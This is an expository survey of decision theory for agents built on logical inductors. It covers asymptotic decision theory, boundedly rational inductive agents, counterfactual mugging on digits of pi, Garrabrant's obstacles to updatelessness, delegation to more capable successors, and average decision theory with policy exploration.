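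Stiennon later commented that the proposal "doesn't quite work". The construction chose Y to carry as much information as possible about X *given the action*, but the theorem and the examples need Y to carry as much information as possible about X without conditioning on the action. The two can differ greatly. For example, if the agent takes both boxes exactly on bonus days, the action already determines X, so even a Y unrelated to the bonus meets the construction's criterion. Stiennon also conceded that much depends on the choice of X, which the designer must supply. The original post expressed the hope that traders could eventually find X themselves.

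Stiennon also set up a test environment that isolates this conflict without a logical inductor. For every action, the agent must output a probability distribution over the utility that action would bring. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility, but with a small probability ε it imposes a random one. The agent receives a prior that correctly describes its own behavior and an observation that may reveal whether the environment is about to impose an action. A good agent earns high utility and gives an accurate distribution for the action that occurs.

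An agent that ignores the observation does fairly well, since every action has positive probability under the prior and the agent can condition on any of them. But it doesn't use whatever else the observation contains. An agent that updates on the observation may learn that no exploration will occur, and then some actions have probability zero and it can't condition on them. Accuracy counts only for the action that occurs, so an agent can do well despite bad estimates for actions the environment rarely imposes. Stiennon had an idea for an optimal agent but left both that idea and the return to logical inductors for later work.

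### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016, needs no exploration. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its situation, called embedders. Each embedder is a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff it would earn. In the 5-and-10 problem, the right embedder returns the action divided by 10. Anyone with enough time can calculate its output even for a strategy the agent never uses, so bets on that output are settled whatever the agent does. The wealthy trader would therefore lose money on its bets about taking the 10.

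The agent must also learn which embedder is right. It puts itself into each embedder and discards those whose expected payoff differs from the payoff it expects in reality. It then picks the remaining embedder with the highest payoff for the best strategy under it, and plays that strategy. If an optimistic embedder is wrong, the agent should find this out by acting on it and getting a lower payoff than expected.

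This procedure succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose again that the full opaque box is worth 10 and the clear box 1. When the embedder for the true problem replaces the agent with "always take one box", the predictor learns to expect this and the payoff is close to 10. When it replaces the agent with "always take both", the predictor learns to expect that and leaves the opaque box empty, so the payoff is close to 1. In effect, the agent copies the strategy that would earn other agents the most. LIDT instead compares the actions available to it on a given day and takes both boxes because that pays 1 more, so it earns less overall.

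Demski's critique, *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, argues that the same habit is disastrous in games. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Say that swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays both 0. The agent plays against another asymptotic decision theory agent and considers three embedders:

- "Copy" puts the chosen strategy in both cars.
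- "Spoofer" puts it in one car and lets the other driver adapt to it.
- "Delusion" puts it in one car, while the other driver goes on believing that it faces an asymptotic decision theory agent.

All three match reality when the agent puts itself into them, so none is discarded. Spoofer has the highest payoff, 1, because a driver who adapts to "always go straight" will swerve. Each agent picks Spoofer and goes straight, expecting the other to give way, and they crash.

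Demski blamed the check against reality. It tests what happens when the agent puts *itself* into the embedder, but it should test the strategy the agent is going to play. "Always go straight" earns 1 in Spoofer and 0 on the road, so the stricter check would discard Spoofer. Demski suspected that the result might behave much like LIDT. Demski also considered blaming the idea that an agent can have another agent's payoff by copying its strategy, but removing that idea would probably also remove the success with the predictor.

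The crash happens only if an embedder can examine the driver's program. Spoofer treats a simple program that always goes straight differently from an agent that always goes straight because it reasoned that it should. If an embedder can respond only to the action, the program and the agent must receive the same payoff, and the ordinary check removes Spoofer after enough crashes.

Chicken still causes trouble in that version. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how the agent wavers between Copy and Delusion. Under Copy, the best strategy is to swerve at random 90% of the time, which yields 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent always used Copy, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time, so going straight would yield 0.9 under Delusion and the agent would switch. The agent reaches equilibrium when it uses Delusion 10% of the time. The opponent then swerves with probability 0.9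 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the expected value is 0.81 under either embedder. But the opponent runs the same program and uses Delusion on the same occasions, so they crash whenever they use it. The agent's actual average is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

According to the post, the agent compares the wrong quantities. Putting "go straight" into Delusion gives 0.81, while putting the agent itself into Delusion, given that it has chosen Delusion, gives 0. The proposed fix is a second filter that multiplies this gap by the probability of choosing the embedder and discards the embedder if the product does not shrink. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the filter discards Delusion and keeps Copy. Multiplying by the probability avoids the usual problem with conditional estimates, because they are unreliable only when the condition is improbable, and then the product is small anyway.

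With this filter, the post proves that the agent's average payoff approaches that of an agent that knew the true embedder from the start. The proof assumes that the list of embedders is finite and includes the true one, that the true embedder passes both filters, and that expected payoffs match actual ones on average. With an infinite list, an optimistic agent could keep pressing a button forever even though it gives an electric shock every time. If, for each n, the list has an embedder that predicts n more shocks and then a reward on every press, some embedder always predicts that the rewards are about to begin. Lengthening the list slowly might help, but the filter would have to become stricter as the list grows, and the post has no guarantee that the true embedder would keep passing it.

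### Testing promises

An embedder can be right about every untaken action and still lead an agent to choose badly. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and colleagues use as a test case, option $a_0$ always pays ½. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ on that problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent chooses $a_0$ with frequency q and works out the value of $a_1$ by putting it into a fixed model of the problem. It values $a_1$ at q, so it switches to $a_1$ when q is above ½ and back to $a_0$ when q is below ½. It settles at q = ½ and earns ¼ on average, half of what it would get by always taking $a_0$. Its estimates are correct in the sense that $a_1$ would have paid 1 every time the agent declined it.

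Oesterheld and colleagues' theory does not address what reward an untaken option would have given. An agent faces an endless series of decisions, and round t has a reward $r_t$, between 0 and 1, only for the option the agent takes. The agent also states an estimate $e_t$ of that reward before receiving it. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent, since in each round it outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $p_t$. The agent can consider any set of programs as hypotheses, such as all those that run within some time limit.

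Their rationality criterion makes two demands. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \;\le\; 0 .$$

Alone, this permits almost anything, since an agent that always takes the worst option and expects little satisfies it. The other demand concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where $p_t > e_t$. To go on rejecting it forever, the agent needs a set M of test rounds, in which it took the recommended option, and the hypothesis must have done badly in them. Its record after T rounds is

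$$L_T = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - p_t),$$

and over the rounds T in which the agent rejects it, this record must fall to minus infinity. A single broken promise is not enough, and neither is a million. An agent that meets both demands for every hypothesis in the set is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA.

To see how the demands work together, suppose that each day the agent can either take a sum of money or bet on a remote binary digit of pi. The sum is 0.3 on odd days and 0.6 on even days. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis, "Cash", always recommends the money and promises that day's sum. The other, "Digit", always recommends the bet and promises 0.49.

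Cash always delivers what it promises, so its record is zero on any set of tests. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some day on the agent's estimate is at least the sum on offer. If the agent kept rejecting Digit, it would have to keep testing it. Assume that nobody with the agent's computing power can predict these digits. The choice of test days then can't favour zeros, so the tests pay 0.5 on average. Digit's record therefore rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent can't keep rejecting Digit either.

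So the agent's estimate eventually stays at or above 0.49 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, an average of 0.545. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. The most anyone can earn without predicting the digits is 0.55, by betting on odd days and taking the money on even days. On average, taking the money on an odd day earns 0.2 less than betting, and betting on an even day earns 0.1 less than taking the money. In the long run, the agent can therefore make the wrong choice on at most 5% of odd days or 10% of even days. Adding hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on lowers these limits towards zero.

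If Digit promised 0.9 instead, it would fall short by an average of 0.4 per test. After 100 tests its record would be around −40, and the agent could reject it as long as further tests kept lowering that record. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that recommends $a_1$ and promises 1 fails every test, because $a_1$ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, while a hypothesis that recommends $a_0$ and promises ½ never fails. A BRIA therefore takes $a_0$ on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

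The theorems on option values generalise these cases. If a quick program can pick out an option in every round and compute its guaranteed reward $\mu_t$, then a BRIA that covers all quick hypotheses gets an average reward of at least the average of the $\mu_t$ in the long run. The same holds if $\mu_t$ is the mean of a random reward, or of a deterministic reward that looks random to the agent. A reward looks random in this sense if no rule within the agent's computing power can pick out rounds where the average differs from the mean. The agent therefore learns to value a bet on a digit of pi as it would a bet on a coin toss, without assigning the digit a probability.

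### How testing differs from exploration

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overpromises loses money and soon cannot bid high enough to win. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost everything will be able to bid again. But the total allowance across all hypotheses shrinks toward zero from round to round, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

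An agent that uses the auction loses much less reward than one that explores at a fixed rate. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the 10 and promises 1. From the second day on, that hypothesis can always bid 1, so the agent's estimate is always 1, and the agent overestimates by 0.5 each day it takes the 5. Total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million days, so the agent takes the 5 at most about 50 times in that period. An LIDT agent with ε at 1% takes it about 5,000 times.

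Unlike an exploring agent, a BRIA has to test only hypotheses that promise a higher reward than it already expects, and it tests those with bad records less often. But it never stops testing altogether, so if a hypothesis keeps recommending a catastrophic action and promising a high reward, the agent must take that action infinitely often. The theory also considers only the current round's reward, so it doesn't protect against actions that do lasting harm.

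With promises, the agent doesn't need random tests. Suppose it picks a number from a list each day and receives that number as its reward. The list is 0.1 and 0.4 on poor days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on good days. One policy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and the largest otherwise. If the agent happens to try the first policy on poor days and the second on good days, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Testing at random would remove this bias, but it needs a source of randomness independent of the environment. With promises, the agent instead compares each policy's reward with what the policy promised for that day. The first policy can promise 0.9 on good days, and no test would give the agent a reason to reject it.

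Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on a random device that an agent might lack. They object to choosing actions with a logical inductor and exploration for the same reason, although they conjecture that an inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA. A BRIA does not need consistent beliefs about mathematics, and they leave open whether a stronger criterion could require such beliefs.

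A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If it were only as fast as they are, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever the agent expected a reward of less than 1, but could never test it.

### Tests in games

In a two-player game, a player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, this is 1, from defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA never averages less than its security level in the long run. They also prove that two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any mix of outcomes in which both average more than their security levels. This second result depends on when the tests happen.

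The proof constructs the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, both might cooperate in 96% of rounds and always estimate their reward at 1.5. In the other 4%, one player tests an action while the other defects. A hypothesis that promises more than 1.5 gets only 1 in its tests if it recommends defecting and 0 if it recommends cooperating, so its record falls without limit and the player may reject it. Neither player overestimates, since each averages at least 0.96 × 2 = 1.92 per round.

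Cooperation survives here because each player defects exactly when the other is running a test. LIDT learns to defect against an imitator because the opponent does not anticipate its exploration. If a BRIA's tests were also unanticipated, it would have the same incentive to defect. Suppose a hypothesis recommended defecting and promised a reward of 3. That promise would be accurate for as long as the opponent kept cooperating, so the agent would have to follow the hypothesis or raise its own estimate above the reward from cooperating. The BRIA criterion does not itself produce the coordinated tests that the proof relies on.

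### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, return to conditional estimates, in a theory of agents that learn by Bayesian updating. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own action as a choice made from outside. Theirs has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as what it observes. After a history h, the agent's prediction of its next observation e if it takes action a is

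$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\; \lambda(e \mid h, a),$$

where λ runs over the universes and w is the weight the agent gives each one. The weights depend on a, so the agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, as evidential decision theory recommends.

An agent playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy might assign 49.5% probability to a universe where both cooperate, 49.5% to one where both defect, and 1% to one where each tosses a coin to decide. If the agent cooperates, that rules out the second universe, so its copy cooperates with probability 99.5% and its expected payoff is 1.99. If it defects, its expected payoff is 1.01. It therefore cooperates, whereas a standard agent would defect.

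The formula requires every action to have a positive probability after every history, which Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to satisfy this condition. The estimates are then well defined, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that both will cooperate and gives the other 1% to the random universe, where coin tosses decide the actions. Its estimate for defecting comes entirely from the coin tosses and equals (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Its estimate for cooperating is only 1.995, so the agent and its copy would both defect.

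Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if its prior gives some weight to the true universe, but the proof covers only predictions of events that actually occur. They point out that a standard Bayesian agent can believe forever that any departure from its usual behavior would be disastrous, because it never departs and so never tests the belief. This can still happen when the agent conditions on a self-prediction.

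*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also constructs a predictor that can reason about programs that use the same predictor. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter who works on similar models places this construction about halfway between logical induction and an older method based on idealised oracles. The discussion also compares the agent with updateless decision theory, but describes it as a rigorous form of evidential decision theory because the agent updates on everything it observes.

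## Why learning mathematics conflicts with keeping early commitments

Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $10 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid the $10. The agent learns the rules before it has computed the digit, but finishes computing it before Omega arrives. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $10.

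At the start, the agent gives even and odd a probability of ½ each, so being willing to pay has an expected value of $45, as it did with the coin. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has a proof that the digit is even. The coin could have landed the other way, but an odd digit would contradict arithmetic. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post about this version of the problem, compares Omega's request to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

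The post nevertheless gives a reason for paying. Imagine an AI that has to write a program to face Omega in its place, and that keeps whatever the program earns. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. Making it pay has the same results for the AI as accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI that would take this bet should therefore write a program that pays, even though the program may by then have a proof that the digit is even. But if the same AI computed the digit and then faced Omega directly, it would refuse to pay.

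### A bet and a mugging with the same stakes

The agent can't solve this by always ignoring the digit. Suppose someone offers it the bet itself and lets it compute the digit before answering. Accepting without computing the digit is worth $45 on average. Computing it and accepting only if it is odd is worth ½ × $100 = $50, so the agent's earlier self wants it to do that.

In the mugging, an agent that acts on the result refuses to pay whenever Omega asks. Omega foresees this and pays nothing when the digit is odd, so the agent's policy is worth $0 instead of $45. The agent's payoff when the digit is odd depends on what it would do if the digit were even, whereas in the bet it depends only on what the agent does when the digit is odd.

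In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent also does worse by using what it has calculated, but the agent itself gains from ignoring the calculation, because it finds the box full. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separades problems like this from the mugging, where the gain goes to a possible agent that the agent asked to pay no longer believes in. Whether paying was a good policy in the mugging depends entirely on the starting probabilities. With these stakes, it was good if the agent gave "odd" a probability above 1/11, and bad otherwise. The post cites asymptotic decision theory as an approach that gets the benefit in problems like Agent Simulates Predictor but not in the mugging.

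### What Omega has to work out

Omega's prediction is harder to define when the coin flip is replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether a digit is odd or even. With a physical coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "heads" however the coin landed. But if the digit is odd, no run of the unaltered program correctly computes an even digit.

Omega could alter the agent's program so that the routine for computing the digit returns "even", then see whether the altered program pays. This works only if Omega can find that routine, which may be spread through the code. The agent may also pay because it suspects it is the altered copy.

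A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed comparing proofs instead. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because their condition is false. Omega would go by the one with the shorter proof. Another commenter asked what happens if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd. The agent might then be unable to make the sentence saying it pays have the shorter proof, and it isn't clear why it should lose money for that.

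The $45 also depends on how Omega picks its question. If Omega looks for obscure statements that it already knows will favour it, an agent that pays loses $10 every time, however uncertain the agent was about them beforehand.

In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter worked through the mugging for an agent that searches for proofs. The agent has time only for short proofs. Omega has time for medium-length proofs, which is enough to simulate the agent, but determining the digit requires a long proof. The agent finds a short proof that paying leads to −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, a total of $9,900. It finds no proof that refusing does better, so it pays.

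The agent finds no proof that refusing does worse, either. For all it can prove, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. Omega could then prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about any agent, and would reward everyone. So the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The commenter thought logical inductors would have the same problem, because an agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that computing it is hard. The reply was that an inductor doesn't need a proof, since it can become confident from experience that such digits are hard to compute.

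### Garrabrant's second obstacle

Garrabrant built the same conflict into a game that an inductor-based agent plays every day. This conflict is the second of the two obstacles to logical inductor decision theory, after the problem of learning what untaken actions would do. Each day n has a bit $b_n$, which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The axioms settle none of these bits. The agent's inductor, P, receives $b_n$ by day n. The game also has a predictor with a much stronger inductor, Q, which receives the bits much later and so still gives $b_n$ even odds on day n. Q can also predict exactly what the agent would do if given either value of the bit.

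(The bits are random, so no program can compute them. To fit them in, Garrabrant has to modify the definition of a logical inductor slightly and give P's deductive process and traders access to a list of the bits.)

The agent again takes a 5 or a 10, and its utility is

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\, b_n\, Q_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)}{1000}.$$

On days when the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if Q predicts that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. On days when the bit is 0, there is no bonus. The agent has four possible policies, and Q predicts each of them correctly:

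| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. Its average is

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.005 + \tfrac12 \times 0.110 = 0.0575,$$

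nearly six times what the agent gets by always taking the 10. But the agent ends up always taking the 10, except when it explores.

Let q be the probability Q assigns to the agent taking the 5 if the bit is 0. When the bit is 0, the agent gets 0.005 from the 5 and 0.010 from the 10. When the bit is 1, it gets (5 + 100q)/1000 from the 5 and (10 + 100q)/1000 from the 10. The 10 is better by 0.005 either way. On a day when the bit is 1, the agent can no longer change how it would have acted if the bit had been 0. On a day when the bit is 0, q has no effect on the agent's utility. The agent therefore takes the 10 on both kinds of day. Q predicts this, so q is close to zero.

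The agent would do better if it never learned the bit. Q can foresee exploration, so if the agent had to act before learning the bit, it would average 0.055 when it explored by taking the 5 and 0.010 when it explored by taking the 10. It would therefore learn to take the 5. Receiving the bit before acting lowers this agent's average payoff by 0.045 a day, although an agent with the best policy would gain 0.0025 a day from the same information.

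### Why better estimates do not help

The agent's estimates in this game are already correct. When the bit is 0, taking the 10 yields 0.010 and taking the 5 would yield 0.005. In the earlier version of the game, where the bonus depended on the agent's own inductor, one could blame exploration, which the inductor couldn't predict. Garrabrant ruled out that explanation by giving the predictor perfect knowledge of what the agent would do. A separate market for every action, or a counterfactual that isn't a conditional probability, would at best give the agent the same two estimates.

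Once the agent knows that the bit is 0, it has no reason to count the days on which the bit is 1. It did have a reason before the bit arrived. It could predict that it would take the 10 either way, and that committing to take the 5 on a 0 would raise its expected utility from 0.010 to 0.0575. If it could edit its own code, it would make that commitment then, but not after seeing a 0. The agent is therefore not reflectively stable, and because tomorrow's bit is always unknown, it has a new reason to rewrite itself every day.

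Garrabrant regards this as a bad sign for any decision theory, especially for anyone who hopes to understand what an agent with that theory will do. If the agent can change its decision procedure, an analysis of the original procedure may not describe the agent for long. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* goes further and considers it a waste of time to study theories that an AI would soon abandon.

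### Secrets and poker

Garrabrant thinks that situations like this game come up all the time, even though the game itself looks contrived. For example, people who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer a question so that their silence will reveal nothing when they do have one. They may lose some goodwill by refusing, just as the player in the game gives something up by taking the 5 when the bit is 0. The same reasoning is common in poker, where a player who bets heavily only with good cards soon wins little with them because opponents learn to fold.

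Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoff makes it best for him to be honest. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing.

But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she would show a low card, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. Before the draw she would want to commit to hiding the card, but after drawing a low one she would want to show it. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with the advantage that nobody is trying to trick Alice. She has to pay 25 cents on a low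 card only because she wants to be able to keep a high one secret.

### Why the Bayesian remedy does not transfer

An ordinary updateless agent handles all of these games. In Garrabrant's, it would go back to its prior, which gives each value of the bit a probability of ½, compare the four policies, and choose the one worth 0.0575. It can do this because a Bayesian agent's beliefs are always its prior conditioned on what it has observed. If it learns D between day m and day n, then for every sentence φ,

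$$P_n(\varphi) = P_m(\varphi \mid D).$$

A Bayesian agent can be updateless by choosing its policy from its prior, without conditioning on observations. This doesn't weaken its reasoning, because the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and conditioning would not make it reason any better.

An inductor's prices don't obey this equation. Suppose that on day m the market prices "N is prime" at 5 cents, because about 5% of numbers of that size are prime. By day n, traders who use a good test for likely primes have grown rich, and the price is 95 cents. The deductive process may have supplied no theorem about N between those days. The price moved because the market became more accurate on such claims, so there is no observation D that the agent could omit to recover the old price while keeping the improved accuracy.

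*Radical Probabilism*, a post on what logical induction implies for the theory of belief, treats such changes as rational. It builds on Richard Jeffrey's view that people may change their minds without being able to name a piece of evidence they conditioned on. The standard objection, that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who updates other than by conditioning, assumes that the bookmaker knows how the person will update. It therefore applies only to people who could predict their own updates, and nobody can predict how they will respond to the result of a computation they haven't run.

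Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about conditional prices applies to the whole sequence of prices, not to the prices on any one day. It therefore doesn't guarantee that conditioning the day 1 prices on everything proved by day 1,000 would give sensible answers.

The agent also can't start with a Bayesian prior over mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich set of axioms. If an agent starts with a computable distribution and conditions on each new proof, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates. Attempts to design a more suitable prior have had their own problems. For example, the prior in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* could already predict the digits of pi.

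A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an ordinary updateless agent as having a fixed collection of possible worlds, where an observation only tells it which one it is in. A proof can change what the agent believes about the collection itself, and so change the value of every strategy it might follow. The agent then has one evaluation from before the proof and another from after it. The commenter didn't know how to balance the two, but leaned towards not paying Omega when the coin is a digit.

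### Delegating to a more capable reasoner

Garrabrant also describes the difficulty as one of delegation. When an agent is uncertain only about the world, we can think of its earliest self as making all the decisions. That self chooses a policy, and later selves look up the action the policy assigns to their observations and take it. They don't need to think, and the earliest self understands exactly what it has delegated.

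An agent that is still learning mathematics can't choose a complete policy in advance, because its later selves will know things that it can't yet work out. The policy would have to cover every mathematical result they might reach, which would make it too large for the agent to store. If the later self may have learned the answers to any 20 yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sets of answers. With two actions available, that makes $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ policies. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is odd to leave this choice to the agent's smaller, earlier self, when choosing a single action later would be much easier. They add that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas a real agent has to be able to think of new possibilities.

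So the early agent is in effect choosing a complicated program to run in the future, one that will reason better than the agent can and in ways it can't predict. Robust delegation is the general problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to act on its behalf. The usual example is a person who builds an AI, and the limited agent is in charge only until the powerful one starts running. Garrabrant claims that being updateless about mathematics is a problem of this kind, but being updateless about observations is not.

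An early agent has to trust its later self's intelligence without checking each decision, much as someone can plan a drive without planning every turn of the wheel. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways for this trust to go wrong in formal systems. If an agent trusts its later self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves, it is inconsistent, for reasons related to Löb's theorem. If it trusts its later self without any such reason, it may put a task off forever, always confident that it will do it later. The results that avoid both problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

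The successor has to serve an agent that knows less than it does. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler, whose wishes may rest on a picture of the world that makes no sense to an adult. In the mugging, the successor can prove that the digit is even, but the early agent wants it to give up $10 anyway, for the sake of a case in which the digit is odd. In the bet, the early agent wants it to use that same proof. The early agent can't list in advance all the problems of either kind that its successor will meet, so the successor has to be able to tell them apart itself.

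## Letting an early stage of the inductor choose the policy

An agent that keeps learning mathematics needs a way to evaluate a choice as though it had not yet learned the answer. Abram Demski proposed two methods. Average decision theory judges a strategy by how well it does over a long series of similar problems. Policy selection lets an early stage of the inductor pick a program, which then decides how to use what the inductor learns later.

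### Judging strategies by their average payoff

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* introduces average decision theory. It assumes that the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles is solved, so that the agent can reliably work out what it would have earned with a different strategy, and asks whether this is enough to overcome the second.

The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems and has a finite list of strategies. Let $U_i^B$ be the utility it would have received on problem i if it had followed strategy B throughout. The average for B over the first n problems is

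$$\bar U_n^B = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^B .$$

Before each problem, the agent compares the strategies' averages over all the problems so far. It keeps its previous strategy unless another one's average is higher by more than a small margin ε. Without the margin, the agent could switch back and forth forever between two strategies with nearly equal averages.

The method's optimality theorem assumes that every strategy's average approaches a limit and that early mistakes don't affect the long-run average, so two strategies that agree from some point on have the same one. Under these assumptions, the agent's own average also approaches a limit, which is at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list. Once the averages have almost stopped moving, each switch takes the agent to a strategy with a higher limit, so on a finite list it can switch only finitely many times. After the last switch,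 the agent behaves like a single strategy, and no other strategy on the list beats that one by more than ε.

This agent pays in counterfactual mugging even when the coin is a digit of pi. Suppose problem n uses the nth decimal digit, with the same stakes as before. Seven of the first ten decimals are odd and three are even, so always paying earns an average of (7 × $100 − 3 × $10)/10 = $67 a round. As far as anyone can tell, odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, so the average should approach $45. Refusing earns nothing. The agent pays even if it has a proof that the current digit is even, because one digit barely changes the average.

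It also handles the bet with the same stakes correctly, since the strategy of computing the digit first has the higher average. The agent never has to decide which knowledge to use and which to ignore, because it compares complete strategies, some of which use the digit.

An agent using asymptotic decision theory refuses to pay in the mugging because it relies on the inductor's best estimate of what it would get now, when the digit is already known. A commenter suggested that averaging works by adding artificial uncertainty about mathematics. Demski agreed, but said this is more like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence you are facing than like forgetting a particular fact.

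Somebody has to choose the sequence, and the agent's decision depends on that choice. If the sequence contains only the even digits, always paying loses $10 every round and the agent refuses, even though each encounter with Omega is the same as before. More generally, if a fraction r of the digits in the sequence are odd, always paying earns 110r − 10 dollars on average, so the agent pays when r is above 1/11, give or take the margin ε. An ordinary updateless agent has the same threshold for the prior probability that the digit is odd, so the choice of sequence plays the same role as the choice of prior and is just as arbitrary.

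Demski's rule of thumb is to prefer the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to. An agent could perhaps do well on many sequences at once, but only if none contains another, and the full list contains the even digits. Demski also doubted that anyone could remove the margin or the restriction to finitely many strategies. The agent also ignores any lasting effects of its early mistakes.

### Exploring where others can see it

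Average decision theory assumes that counterfactual estimates are available. An inductor-based agent normally gets them by exploring, but if nobody foresees the exploration, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. *Predictable Exploration* instead considers exploring on a schedule that others can work out in advance, so that the agent would learn how the world responds when it takes an action reliably.

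This approach has two difficulties. First, if the agent's own inductor can foresee the exploration, then on any given day the price of every action but one is close to zero, and the estimates for those actions again depend on ratios of tiny prices. Second, the agent learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Predictably taking one box works well because the predictor fills the box, but predictably cooperating invites the other player to defect. With the earlier payoffs, the agent gets 0 when it predictably cooperates and 1 when it predictably defects.

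Demski addresses the problem with games by having the agent explore policies instead of actions. A full policy covering every possible set of prices would again be far too large, but a small part of it may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can be a rule that takes the agent's estimate of the probability that the other player cooperates and returns the probability with which the agent cooperates. For example, NicerBot takes an estimate q and cooperates with probability q + δ, capped at 1, where δ is small.

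An opponent who knows that it faces NicerBot, and whose q NicerBot estimates correctly, has an expected payoff of

$$1 + 2(q+\delta) - q \;=\; 1 + q + 2\delta$$

as long as q is no more than 1 − δ. This rises with q, so cooperating more is in the opponent's own interest. With δ at 0.01, the opponent does best by cooperating 99% of the time. It then gets 2.01 and NicerBot gets 1.98, whereas NicerBot gets only 0.99 from an opponent who always defects. So suppose the agent now and then explores by adopting NicerBot, and the opponent can see this. The opponent cooperates, the agent finds that the policy pays almost 2, and it begins to use NicerBot on ordinary days as well.

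Demski points out problems with this story. LIEDT and LICDT defect against NicerBot, so the agent would not get the good result against them. A shrewder opponent might also defect, to teach the agent a more generous policy. Suppose the opponent holds out for a version with δ = 0.4. It can then cooperate only 60% of the time while the agent always cooperates, which gives the opponent 2.4 and the agent 1.2. The agent would still prefer this to the 1 it gets when both defect, so it might learn to accept.

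Exploring over policies also helps in games where the agent should be unpredictable. In matching pennies, an agent loses if it predictably shows either heads or tails, so trying each action predictably teaches it only that both are bad. An agent that explores policies can instead try basing its action on a self-referential sentence whose truth value the opponent cannot predict. As a commenter on the post noted, the agent's action is then hard to predict even if the opponent can predict that it will adopt this policy.

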